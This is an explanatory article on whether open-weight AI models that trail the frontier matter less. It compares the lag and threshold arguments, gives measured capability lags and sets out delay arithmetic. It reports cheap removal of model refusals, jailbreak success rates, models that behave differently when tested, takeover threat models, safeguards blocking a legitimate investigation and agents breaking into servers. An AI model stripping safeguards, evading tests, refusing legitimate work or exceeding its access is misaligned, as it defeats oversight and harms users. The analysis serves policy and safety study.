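# Open-Weight Models Behind the Frontier: Absolute Danger Thresholds and Relative Capability

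## What is the argument about open models that trail the frontier?

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Developers of closed models, such as Claude from the American company Anthropic, keep the weights private and let people use the models only through a service the developer controls. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Zhipu AI (which makes GLM and is known outside China as Z.ai).

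For several years, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by some months. Some people conclude that the behaviour of open-weight models matters less, because a stronger model always exists. Others reply that a model that can help someone make a pandemic virus is dangerous no matter how many better models exist. Both arguments depend on what a developer gives up when it publishes weights, and on the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do.

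The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to a model, from one that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and programming access, to a release of weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use. People often call any downloadable model "open source", though most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Both arguments depend on whether people outside the company have the weights.

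The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given time, including those a developer has built but restricted, such as Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) recount in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic opened that model only to trusted cyber defenders, to give them a head start on attackers. The frontier also includes models that no outsider has tested. Outside measurements cannot cover these, so published comparisons may understate how far ahead the frontier is. The usual measure of distance from the frontier is the capability lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. A capability gap, by contrast, is the difference in test points on a single date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study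 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag in hacking skill at four to seven months.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can do, while a disposition is something it tends to do, such as refusing, obeying, cutting corners or resisting shutdown. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In a test of its capability to exploit flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web-page code, it built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. It also showed a disposition to refuse, turning down sets of harmful requests more than 90% of the time.

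Both figures come from Anthropic's tests, as reported by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The same tests show how easily a model's refusals can be reduced without much change in its capability. After Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of the model, its refusal rate fell to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, while its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same.

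### What publication ends

A developer that keeps a model's weights private and then discovers bad behaviour can retrain the model and replace the old version for every user at once. It can also monitor requests for signs of misuse, restrict who may use the model and for what, or withdraw it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could see the misuse in part because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees.

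For copies that people have already downloaded, publication ends every one of these options:

- Retraining produces a new set of weights, but the old set stays on other people's disks, and nobody has to accept the update.
- Monitoring stops because a private copy sends nothing back to the developer.
- Restriction stops because whoever runs the copy decides who may use it. There is no account to ban.
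- Withdrawal works only in part. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

AISI describes the loss as permanent. Many honest users want that permanence, sometimes with good reason, because no provider can then change or discontinue the tool they use. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, and the company turned to open-weight models for help.

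Keeping the weights private preserves the developer's options only as long as the weights stay secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would have the same control over the stolen model as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and the stolen model would be stronger.

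The option to retrain also bears on corrigibility, a model's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Safety researchers care a great deal about corrigibility, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. People sometimes offer the developer's power to retrain as a substitute. They reason that a developer that holds the only copy of a model can stop the machines and overwrite the weights whether or not the model cooperates.

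A developer can fully correct a model after release only if it notices the problem and controls every copy. Bengio and colleagues report that models more commonly distinguish test settings from real use than before, which makes problems harder to catch before release. The developer loses control of the copies once it publishes the weights. People who download the model can still retrain or switch off their own copies, but those who like the bad behaviour or haven't noticed it won't. A developer therefore has to get an open-weight model's dispositions right before release.

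Corrigibility makes an open-weight model less likely to act against its operator, but even perfect corrigibility doesn't protect against an operator with bad intentions. Whoever runs a downloaded copy is in charge of it, and a model that accepts correction from that person will also accept retraining towards harmful ends.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Publication would cost much less if developers could build in refusals that nobody could remove. So far they can't.

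AISI found that its July 2026 tests of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its refusals did not last. RAND, an American research institute, looked at open-weight models in relation to biology. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, called removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" and judged that many capable actors could do it.

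According to *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, a Turkish news report by DonanımHaber on Anthropic's tests, researchers with no previous experience of the technique they used spent about $4,400 on computing to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from above 90% to 3%. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of the same work at about $1,200. The difference matters little in practice, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Many users need not pay anything, because other developers posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, had already counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately tuned to lack safeguards.

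An attacker also doesn't always have to alter the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is comparing a rival's product with its own here, which is a reason to discount the contrast somewhat. There is less reason to discount the finding about open-weight models, since a government institute and an independent research organisation reached much the same view. Guerra adds that closed models are not tamper-proof either. Their developers can at least fix a vulnerability after someone finds it.

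Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can protect a model against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may reduce the model's useful abilities. Casper gives a similar factor, but finds that a fairly modest effort still overcomes this protection. Filtering limits what a model knows, so it lowers a capability without changing the model's dispositions. OpenAI made a related case for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, reporting that versions retrained for harm still did not reach high capability thresholds. A safety case of this kind can hold even if all of a model's refusals are removed, because it depends on what the model is unable to do.

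Dispositions that the user wants should last too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 and turn it against the person it was working for. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded, and the owner of a copy has good reason to keep that protection. Refusals are so fragile because they constrain the owner, who also holds the weights. Even so, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them, so the dispositions of the published version still govern a lot of ordinary use.

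### The lag argument

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, makes the case that the threat of a takeover by open-weight AI is limited. It assumes that the big companies get their closed models under control before someone releases a dangerous open-weight model. The essay puts the closed models' lead at about six months. In that time, the well-behaved systems can warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. The author expects the balance between attack and defence to favour them afterwards as well.

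In a more general form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

L1. Open-weight models trail the frontier and will go on trailing it.

Open-weight models trail the frontier, so by the time one reaches any given level of ability, stronger systems already exist. If those systems behave well, people can use them to defend against the open-weight model. Otherwise, the stronger systems largely determine what happens, and the open-weight model adds little further harm.

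L3. How much harm a model can do depends on how its ability compares with that of the systems around it.

L4. Therefore the dispositions of a trailing model matter less than those of frontier models.

The essay develops only the hopeful half of L2. The other half answers the objection that the closed models might be dangerous too. If they are, they are the bigger problem, and they arrive first. The essay supports L1 with the record of several years and with the point that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it, so a release does not turn them into rival frontier laboratories.

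The argument fails without L3, which often goes unstated. A stronger system elsewhere matters only if it changes what the weaker one can accomplish.

The essay applies this reasoning to AI takeover and finds human misuse more troubling. It argues for patience about misuse for a different reason. Governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly to them, so the first small AI-assisted attack will lead to a ban well before a large attack happens. But open releases are irreversible, which weakens this argument. A ban can stop new releases and remove models from hosting sites, but it cannot recall copies already on private machines, including those of the people it is meant to stop. The essay also concedes that bioterrorism attempts are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning.

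### The threshold argument

The opposing argument is based on a danger threshold, a fixed level of ability above which a model makes a specified serious harm substantially more likely.

T1. Some serious harms have a danger threshold.

Some of these harms have targets that do not become more resistant as AI improves. The likelihood of those harms depends on the model's own ability, and stronger models elsewhere do little to reduce it.

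T3. Open-weight models keep improving, so one of them will cross each such threshold after the first closed model does, and the delay will equal the lag.

T4. Nobody can recall published weights, so from then on copies above the threshold stay in circulation, beyond their developer's correction.

T5. Therefore the release of a model above a threshold, and the dispositions it has on release, matter in full whatever its rank.

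The usual example for T2 is biology. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that sufficiently capable models could quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. A six-month lead would not give defenders enough time. Amodei's statement should not count as evidence that T2 is true, because he raises this as a question for testing before release and his company sells closed models. Guerra, at RAND, however, argues that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path that also includes obtaining materials and building, testing and releasing the agent. A model that gives expert answers may therefore still be well below the level of capability at which attacks become much more likely.

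*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on open models, applies the threshold worry to the defences Amodei has proposed. It argues that open models will probably undermine most or all of them, partly because users can remove the guardrails that companies rely on.

That fragility also affects how to read T5. Someone who wants to do harm can remove a model's refusals, so the danger from that person depends far more on the model's ability than on the dispositions it was published with. Those dispositions matter when the danger comes from what the model does without being asked.

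### The premise on which they part

Proponents of the threshold argument and the lag argument can agree that open-weight models trail stronger systems, keep improving, and can't be recalled. They disagree over whether harm depends on how a model compares with the systems around it (L3) or whether some harms depend on the model's own ability against a fixed target (T2).

A harm that fits L3 is a relative hazard, and one that fits T2 is an absolute hazard. A steady lead for defenders can limit the harm from a relative hazard while the lead lasts, but it only postpones the harm from an absolute one. In the absolute case, the lead's value depends on what defenders do in the preparation window, the time from when a capability is first observed in closed models to when it reaches open-weight ones.

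L3 could be roughly right about some harms, such as hacking, and wrong about others, such as pandemics. Defenders can use stronger AI to make software more secure. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical programs, and once they fix a vulnerability, weaker models can't exploit it either. But a better model doesn't protect a population without immunity to a new virus until someone has developed, manufactured and delivered a vaccine.

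## How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates published since late 2025 put open-weight models two to ten months behind closed ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in method.

### Working out a lag

Evaluators measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model on a test, then calculating how much later the open-weight model was released.

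In AISI's study of hacking skill, for example, researchers gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

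Other tests give different estimates of how far behind the same model is. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one measure of general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

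| Test | Closed model at GLM-5.2's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.1 months |
| Attack on a simulated network, AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6.7 months |

The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, dating each open-weight model from the day its weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the closed model it had matched was 93 days old. The lag is therefore lowest at release and grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The leading American open-weight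 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

A lag can be measured only after an open-weight model reaches a closed model's level, so every measured lag describes the past. AISI warns about this limit in its own results, where GLM-5.2 caught up with closed models from February. That result doesn't predict how long open-weight models will take to match the large jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

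### The main estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the state of the art by three months on average, or about 7 points on the index. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the analysis in May and found a gap of four months, or 8 points, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

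The change from three months to four could easily be noise. The data Epoch AI published with the May estimate gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval runs from below the score of GPT-5, from August 2025, to above the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026. Errors in the scale probably push many models' scores in the same direction, so comparisons between models should be more reliable than the interval suggests. Even so, one model's score isn't precise enough to determine its lag to within a month.

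AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It trusts the four-month figure more because that figure is based on many short tasks, while the seven-month figure is based on only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

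CAISI borrows its method, item response theory, from the testing of students. It assumes that model *i* has an ability θᵢ, that task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model solves the task with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to about 91%. The formula represents ability as a single number, which is a strong simplification for models that are excellent at school mathematics and much weaker at long projects.

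CAISI estimated hacking ability separately and placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its short tasks. The two institutes agree less about DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind in general ability, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. On AISI's simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

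In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a test of building attacks from known browser flaws. The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it is based on only that benchmark of 41 tasks. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest closed models.

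Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which that average obscures. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, was the first model to complete AISI's simulated networks from end to end, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Open-weight models therefore achieved a first success only three or four months later, but they were still much less reliable than the best closed models, which succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. An attacker who can retry may care more about the delay before a first success than about the gap in reliability.

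Later figures for hacking don't show the lag continuing to shrink. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Earlier that year, a study using 291 tasks by the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

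Forecasts that open-weight models are about to catch up have a poor record. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's headline index and got a lag of zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe this result, because the average lag across all 18 of Artificial Analysis's tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

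### Why the estimates differ

A developer can make a lag look close to zero by picking the right test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3. The model scores 84.5% at finding vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4% at turning them into working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

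Old tests also hide differences between models. On CAISI's three school mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 and four other leading models all scored 95% or more, so those tests can hardly separate them. An average that includes enough such tests will make the gap look small. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using one fixed set of benchmarks for every model is therefore a mistake, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

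**Public and private tests.** Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on the nine public ones and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private test CAISI wrote, which involves translating programs from one programming language to another, they scored 42% and 61%. GLM-5.2 also scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

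Private tests can exaggerate the lag too. Evaluators running these tests often use outside hosting companies for open-weight models, and some of those companies run the models badly. Bad hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce the developer's published scores. The longer lag on private tests is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, though nobody has measured this well on real jobs.

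A model's score depends on how long it is allowed to work and on the software around it. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a human would need. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that this measure had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than the lag it reported for open-weight models. An open-weight model might not gain as much from extra tokens, but evaluators who choose different budgets are likely to get different results.

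Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that the biggest swings in its tests came from adding software that pointed a model at the right parts of the code, rather than from changing the model. Time limits can also vary. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai adjusted the limit in one of its hacking tests for each model's speed, so a "six-hour" result doesn't mean six hours of actual time.

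AISI found a lag of about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network. It couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The second explanation would matter beyond hacking, since most valuable work and most serious crime take many steps.

**Unreleased models.** Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score in private before any released model did. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, the lag behind the true frontier is three months longer than the published figure. Restricted models cause a similar problem. CAISI includes one of them, Mythos Preview, in its comparisons, but Raschka counts only models the public can use.

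### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is usually much cheaper than independently working out how to produce answers of that quality.

It is hard to know how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a data analysis company, suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, so any distillation from it must have happened late in training. Any distillation also did not transfer all of the two models' abilities, since CAISI measured GLM-5.2 well below both at hacking.

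A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that unauthorised copies only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". If so, distillation makes the lag look shorter than it is. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes this with a test of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on a private set of real vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. One company's internal test is weak evidence, but tuning to public benchmarks can't explain the result.

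Developers who depend on distillation can't eliminate the lag, because they have to wait for the stronger model, collect its answers, and then train and publish their own model. They would also struggle to collect those answers if closed developers stopped offering their best models to the public.

### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

The speed at which the frontier moves connects the lag to the gap:

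gap in points ≈ lag in months × points gained per month

If progress is 2 points a month, a four-month lag is a gap of 8 points. If progress doubles to 4 points a month and the lag stays at four months, the gap becomes 16 points. The same lag then leaves someone using an open-weight model much further behind someone using the best closed model.

Epoch AI's May averages, a lag of four months and 8 points, happen to fit the slower case. But they don't measure the speed of progress, because real scores rise in jumps. For example, the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was also about 8 points but took more than eight months.

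When the frontier slows down, an open model can be months behind and still score almost as well as the best closed models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates for open models, has tracked the gap across leading benchmarks. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's figures as 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 that August, close to zero in February 2025 after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 3.3 in mid-2026. Yet R1 was 130 days late by Raschka's count. Mozilla and Raschka used different tests, but both results could hold even on the same tests if closed models' scores had barely risen in those four months.

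Whether a gap is growing can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Lyptus Research puts both the lag and the doubling time at 5.7 months, so open-weight models can handle hacking tasks about half the length of those closed models can handle. When closed models can handle three-hour tasks, open-weight models can handle tasks of an hour and a half. Two doublings later, the figures are twelve hours and six hours. The lag and the ratio are unchanged, but the difference has grown from an hour and a half to six hours.

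There is some evidence that frontier progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's records of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of training, so lower is better. METR calculated that it had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, and nobody can convert the change directly into index points. But if ability has improved even a little faster as a result, a four-month lag is now a larger gap than it was a year ago.

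By contrast, Mozilla's figures show the gap narrowing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's analysis of how long a task models can complete, which uses data up to September 2026. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months, with the task length doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Dborin's example is a reason to doubt that they will continue, and the closed-model trend includes little of whatever progress will eventually come from an acceleration in pretraining during 2026.

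### What a pause would do

Suppose the frontier gains 2 points a month, open-weight models are four months behind, and every closed developer stops training for six weeks. If open-weight developers continue at their usual pace, the gap falls from 8 points to 5. After the pause, open-weight models take two and a half months, instead of four, to match each new level that closed models reach.

The pause shortens the lag because closed developers reach each capability level later, while open-weight developers reach it when they would have anyway. If open-weight developers rely on distilling closed models or copying their methods, the pause will slow them down too, and much of the old lag will return. A pause by a single company has less effect because competitors that keep going then set the frontier.

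A company could also keep training and pause only its releases. Published comparisons would then show open-weight models catching up, because outsiders can't test unreleased models, while the gap to the best model in existence stayed the same or grew. Other developers also couldn't distil the unreleased models' answers. Anyone using the public lag to judge whether a pause is working would need to know whether it covers training or only releases.

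### When can ordinary people run it?

The usual lag of about four months applies to open-weight models that most people can't run at home. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips. On the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below.

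Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, hobbyists can run a model at a given level roughly eight months after the first open-weight model reaches it. But the finding is more than a year old, and faster progress at the frontier could have lengthened or shortened the lag.

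Renting makes hardware much less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A company that hosts a model for customers can still watch for misuse and close accounts. A user who rents bare servers and installs the weights has much more privacy, but needs money and some technical skill. For an organised group, the lag therefore ends roughly when the weights are released, while for a person with one graphics card it may last most of a year.

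## What does a lag buy if danger begins at a fixed level?

How much harm a lag prevents, when it can only postpone a danger, depends mostly on how long defenders need to prepare.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the first closed model crosses a danger threshold at time t. Open-weight models trail by L months, so the first of them crosses at t + L. Defenders start work at t and need D months to make the capability harmless, perhaps by repairing the software it can break into or by producing a vaccine. For some number of months, anyone can download a dangerous model and the defences aren't ready:

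exposure = max(0, D − L)

The exposure is zero if defenders finish before the open-weight model arrives. Five months is a reasonable value for L, given AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking.

| Time defenders need (D) | Exposure with a 5-month lag | Exposure with a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 36 months | 31 months | 26 months |

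A lag removes the danger only when D is short. If D is three months, doubling the lag from five months to ten changes nothing, because five months is already enough. If D is 36 months, doubling the lag cuts the exposure by only about a sixth.

While L is less than D, each month of lag is still useful because it shortens the exposure by a month. Suppose every exposed month carries a 2% chance of a successful attack. The chance of at least one attack is about 47% over 31 months and 41% over 26 months. A 41% risk is still far from safe, but cutting the chance of a pandemic by six percentage points would justify a great deal of effort.

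The formula assumes that nobody can misuse the closed models in the meantime. The online journal Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. For that group, the lag was close to zero. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. A state agency might steal the weights or distil the model, while a small company that wants to defend itself usually can't. So L differs between groups, and the published lag may overstate the delay for the most capable attackers.

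### Adaptation buffers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the leading developers' models and then spread. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and let each developer train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). The developers with the largest budgets therefore keep finding new capabilities while smaller developers catch up on earlier ones.

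Pilz and colleagues call the preparation window a critical period. Their basic model covers only developers who train their own systems. Publishing weights can end the period much sooner, because people who download a model don't have to pay for its training.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Toner, an AI policy researcher, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep catastrophically misusable AI away from malicious people indefinitely. She expects the proposal to fail because the cost of reproducing a fixed capability falls steeply once someone has achieved it. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

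The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Published weights have no such bottleneck, which makes them harder to control. Even with it, enforcing nuclear controls has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner's buffer can begin before t. It starts when people can clearly forecast that a dangerous capability is coming, which may be well before any model has it. If defenders start F months before the first closed model crosses the threshold, the formula becomes:

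exposure = max(0, D − L − F)

With a five-month lag, defenders would need seven months of warning to eliminate the exposure if D is 12 months, and 31 months of warning if D is 36 months. A month of earlier warning reduces exposure as much as a month of lag, provided defenders act on it, and it doesn't require anyone to withhold a model. Toner supports both limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities and better forecasting, including trials that measure how much models help people with biological weapons.

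*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar approach called societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm that results when a given capability has spread to a given extent. Work done in advance can reduce D as well as start it earlier. For example, a government with vaccine factories ready needs less time to respond after a new threat appears.

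Toner doesn't promise that any of this will be enough. Fast progress could bring several new threats within a few years. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no lag in which to adapt. She excludes AI takeover from the argument because people have much less experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

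### If no defence ever arrives

For some capabilities, D may have no end. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

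Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives are so varied that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

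In this account, a vulnerability opens when the dangerous capability arrives and closes when affordable protection does. If no protection is possible, the vulnerability stays open, so D and the exposure are both infinite, whatever the lag. A five-month lag still provides five months of safety, but no defensive project finished in that time will end the danger. The remaining option is to change the default condition through far more effective policing or global governance. Either would restrict freedom, a drawback Bostrom takes seriously.

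Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and the argument doesn't show that any existing AI model is a black ball. But it does show that a lead of a few months can't be a general defense against absolute hazards. Anyone who relies on the lead has to explain, for each capability, what will make it harmless and when.

### One formula for both kinds of hazard

The delay arithmetic treats the target as unchanged until defenders finish their work. In practice, their own AI may make the target a little harder to attack every month. The formula below allows for this. It is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

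P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d − k·b)))

P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, a is the model's ability, d is the target's fixed difficulty, b is the gain in defenders' AI since the starting date, and k is the share of that gain that reaches the target, from 0 to 1.

When k is 0, the formula has the same form as the one CAISI uses to relate a model's ability to a task's difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) identifies this form as the Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a closely related formula to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The illustration reduces ability to a single number, as CAISI's scale and theirs do.

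Take a model that is slightly too weak for its target, so that a − d = −1, and let b start at 0. P is then 0.27. Now let the model and the defenders' AI each improve by 2:

| Share of the defensive gain that reaches the target (k) | Chance of success (P) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 |

At k = 0 the hazard is purely absolute, and the defenders' better AI has made no difference. At k = 1 it is purely relative, and the model is no more likely to succeed than before, even though it is much more capable. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) makes a similar comparison using a queueing model, with AI speeding up either both attack and defence fourfold or attack alone. When only attackers have AI, the expected size of the attack surface (the weaknesses open to them) grows substantially.

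The formula also gives the value of a lag. Suppose frontier AI improves by g units a month, defenders use it at once, and attackers use open-weight models that are L months behind. Measure ability from the frontier's level on the starting date. After T months, b = g·T and a = g·(T − L), so:

a − d − k·b = (1 − k)·g·T − g·L − d

If k is below 1, the right-hand side keeps growing, and P eventually passes any given level short of certainty. The lag delays that moment by L / (1 − k) months. A five-month lag delays it by five months at k = 0, ten months at k = 0.5 and fifty months at k = 0.9. If k is exactly 1, the growing term disappears, and the lag keeps P down for as long as the lag lasts.

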